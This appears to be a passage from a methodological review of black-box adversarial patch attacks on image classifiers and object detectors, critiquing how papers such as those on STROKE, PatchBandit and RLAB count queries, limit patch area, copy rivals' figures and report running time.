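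A fair report needs either a hard limit on every image or the distribution of areas used. With the coverage of each fooled image, Gupta and colleagues could plot fooling rate against area, and readers could look up the rate at exactly 2%. That rate would slightly understate what STROKE can do under a hard limit, because with such a limit it would have started replacing marks sooner.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) includes such a plot for PatchBandit, an attack on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. PatchBandit starts with a small square patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls. On the detector YOLOv5, its variants succeed on 20 to 30% of images by a patch width of 40 pixels and on 45 to 50% by 80 pixels.

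The paper also reports the median area, which is 8.3% of the image for the standard version and 14.8% for a version with a fixed patch. A median is better than a nominal area, but it doesn't show how large the patches became on the hardest images. The paper's combined score, median queries multiplied by median area, obscures patch size further. The fixed-patch version has the lowest score on YOLOv5 because it needs so few queries, even though its patch covers nearly twice as much of the image.

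### Copied figures and reruns

Gupta and colleagues say that their main table mixes their own results with published ones, and they reran some of the competing methods as a check. Each cell below gives a fooling rate and an average over all images, with a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Rival and test | Copied | Rerun | STROKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS, ResNet-50, 1% | 88.2%, 1,990 | 83.3%, 2,406 | 92.8%, 1,469 |
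| Patch-RS, ResNet-50, 2% | 93.6%, 1,408 | 92.4%, 1,557 | 98.4%, 796 |
| Patch-RS, ViT-B/16, 1% | 86.2%, 2,175 | 82.1%, 3,589 | 95.8%, 1,106 |
| Patch-RS, ViT-B/16, 2% | 91.8%, 1,524 | 94.3%, 2,915 | 95.2%, 1,131 |
| IMPACT, ResNet-50, 2% | 96.4%, 1,044 | 95.8%, 839 | 98.4%, 796 |

The paper calls the Patch-RS reruns "broadly consistent" with the earlier figures. That is reasonable for the fooling rates, which differ by five points or less, but not for the query counts on ViT-B/16, which are 65% and 91% higher in the reruns.

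The original test of Patch-RS supports the rerun results for ResNet-50. Croce and colleagues used a patch of 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, and found a fooling rate of 79.5% with an average of 2,808 queries. A patch covering 1% should do slightly better, and the rerun's 83.3% and 2,406 queries fit that more closely than the copied 88.2% and 1,990. But the copied and rerun fooling rates differ by only about two standard errors, so using different images could explain the gap.

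The copied IMPACT figures also fail a simple check. Raising the query limit from 5,000 to 10,000 adds at most 5,000 queries for each image on which the attack failed under the lower limit. At the 1% setting, IMPACT failed on 12.8% of images under the lower limit and 10.0% under the higher one, so its average over all images should rise by between 500 and 640 queries, but it rises by 282. STROKE's average rises by 424, within its predicted range of 360 to 500. IMPACT's two figures may come from separate runs with different settings, or its averages may not count each failure as the full limit. Either way, readers can't treat them as two points on one success curve.

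STROKE's advantage over Patch-RS on ResNet-50 grows in the reruns. At 2%, its fooling rate is six points higher, with about half the queries. On ViT-B/16 at 2%, the lead in fooling rate shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9, which could easily be chance, but STROKE needs well under half as many queries.

The claim that STROKE needs fewer queries than IMPACT doesn't hold up. STROKE's advantage falls from 24% to 5%, and it depends on how many queries are counted for each failure. Over successes alone, the averages are about 646 queries for STROKE and 437 for IMPACT. Survivor bias may explain STROKE's higher average, since it fooled about 13 more of the 500 images. Those extra images are fairly good evidence that STROKE has a higher fooling rate, though the different area rules could explain them.

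IMPACT does better in the targeted results on ResNet-50, with 57.8% against 43.0% at the 2% setting. This comparison uses copied figures, but the gap of nearly 15 points is much larger than any difference between the copied and rerun rates.

### What counts as one query

Gupta and colleagues count "candidate-evaluation rounds". In each round, STROKE tests one altered version of every image it is still attacking, so each round is one query per image. The count leaves out the first query, on the unaltered photograph, which makes almost no difference to an average of 796 but would matter more for an attack with a median of one or two queries.

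Other papers count search steps, each of which can take several queries. Tariolle and Yger report all their results in iterations, which take one query each for Square Attack but 1.4 to 1.5 for SimBA. In their main test, SimBA averaged 5,426 iterations over all images and Square Attack averaged 1,076, a ratio of five. Measured in queries, SimBA's average is roughly 7,600 to 8,100, and the ratio is more than seven. Both attacks were limited to 10,000 iterations, which allowed SimBA about 14,000 to 15,000 queries per image. Comparing SimBA with and without Tariolle and Yger's modification is safer, because both versions use the same kind of step.

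The error can be much larger, as in PatchBandit's results. MohajerAnsari and colleagues write that PatchBandit needs a median of 49 calls on YOLOv5, "over three orders of magnitude fewer" than a rival's 110,000 queries. But their results table lists a median of 1,079 queries for the same test. The two numbers are consistent if each of the 49 calls is an iteration of 22 queries, with one more query for the unaltered image. In that case, PatchBandit uses about 100 times fewer queries than the rival, not 2,000. The rival also uses its queries to make one patch that works on many images, whereas PatchBandit starts again for each image.

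Counting iterations can also hide differences between versions of one attack. A variant of PatchBandit also tests each patch under random transformations, so that the patch keeps working when the view changes. By the same arithmetic, this variant takes 51 iterations instead of 49, an increase of 4%. But each iteration now needs 31 queries, so the total rises from 1,079 to 1,582 queries, an increase of 47%.

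The most extreme case is RLAB, an attack that uses reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it fooled ResNet-50 on every image with an average of 178 queries. RLAB divides the image into squares of 2 × 2 pixels. At each step, it measures how adding noise to each square changes the probability of the correct class, and a trained network sets how many squares to distort and how many to restore.

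A 224 × 224 image contains 12,544 such squares. A classifier returns one set of scores per image, so measuring each square separately takes 12,544 queries. That alone exceeds the paper's limit of 3,500 queries per image, so the average of 178 can't include these queries and probably counts steps. If every step needs a full measurement, 178 steps take about 2.2 million queries. At Google's former price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, they would cost more than $3,300 for one photograph.

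Sarkar and colleagues describe the measurement as a parallel operation that takes "just a few GPU cycles". It may take little compute for someone testing their own network, but an attacker would still have to send every altered image to the service. After an attack succeeds, RLAB also removes unnecessary noise, and each removal needs another query to check that the label is still wrong. The paper doesn't say whether the average includes these checks.

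Training the agent takes additional queries, because it learned its strategy by repeatedly running the classifier on 80% of the validation images. The paper introducing *Square Attack* makes a similar objection to attacks that use substitute networks, whose low query counts leave out the computation needed to train the substitutes. Training queries are made only once, so they matter less per image in a large attack, but an attacker has to make them before fooling the first image.

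### A limit of 3,500 beside limits of 10,000

Sarkar and colleagues stopped RLAB after 3,500 queries, by their count, and compared it with attacks limited to 10,000. They present the lower limit as a point in RLAB's favour. They are right as far as the fooling rate is concerned, since RLAB succeeded on every image with fewer queries allowed.

The unequal query limits favour RLAB's average, because the paper averages over successes only and such averages tend to rise with the limit. Suppose a rival averages 400 queries over its successes, and 2% of those successes took 6,000 queries each. Stopping it at 3,500 would lower its average to 286 and slightly reduce its fooling rate. RLAB's average would be the same under either limit, because it had no failures. Sarkar and colleagues could have removed the problem by reading every attack's success curve at 3,500 queries.

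Several of the rivals' figures are unreliable for other reasons. The SimBA-DCT row lists an average of 1,665 queries, an average L2 size of 3.98 and a fooling rate of 98.6%, but Guo and colleagues reported those results for basic SimBA. Their average for SimBA-DCT was 1,283 queries. The table also repeats Guo and colleagues' figures for Bandits, 5,251 queries and a fooling rate of 80.5%. In the Square Attack paper's tests on the same network with an L2 limit of 5, Bandits averaged 939 queries over successful attacks and had a fooling rate of 93.2%.

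The table lists Square Attack with an average of 401 queries and limits in both L2 and L∞. Its inventors reported 616 queries under the L2 limit and 73 under the L∞ limit. RLAB's figure of 178, which excludes the queries used to measure each square, is lower than 616 but higher than 73.

### Running time

Gupta and colleagues also timed all three attacks on ResNet-50 at the 2% setting. They used the same GPU, images and method of counting queries for each.

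| Attack | Average queries | Seconds per image | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 796 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Patch-RS | 1,557 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| IMPACT | 839 | 22.53 | 27 |

STROKE and IMPACT use almost the same number of queries, but IMPACT takes about 100 times as long. Both attack the same network, so most of IMPACT's time must go into its own calculations. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to its evolutionary search, which works with a population of candidate patches. Running time also depends on how well the code uses the GPU, so a faster implementation of IMPACT might reduce some of the difference without changing its queries.

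Researchers testing their own network care more about time than queries, because they pay for computing time and not per image. At these speeds, attacking 10,000 images would take STROKE 37 minutes, Patch-RS about two hours and IMPACT more than two and a half days. They might well prefer Patch-RS to IMPACT, even though Patch-RS needs nearly twice as many queries and fools slightly fewer images.

Against an online service, IMPACT becomes faster than Patch-RS. If each answer takes a tenth of a second and the attack sends one query at a time, the queries take about 80 seconds per image for STROKE, 84 for IMPACT and 156 for Patch-RS. IMPACT's own calculations add about 22 seconds, bringing its total to about 106. At Google's old price, the queries for each image would cost $1.19 with STROKE, $1.26 with IMPACT and $2.34 with Patch-RS.
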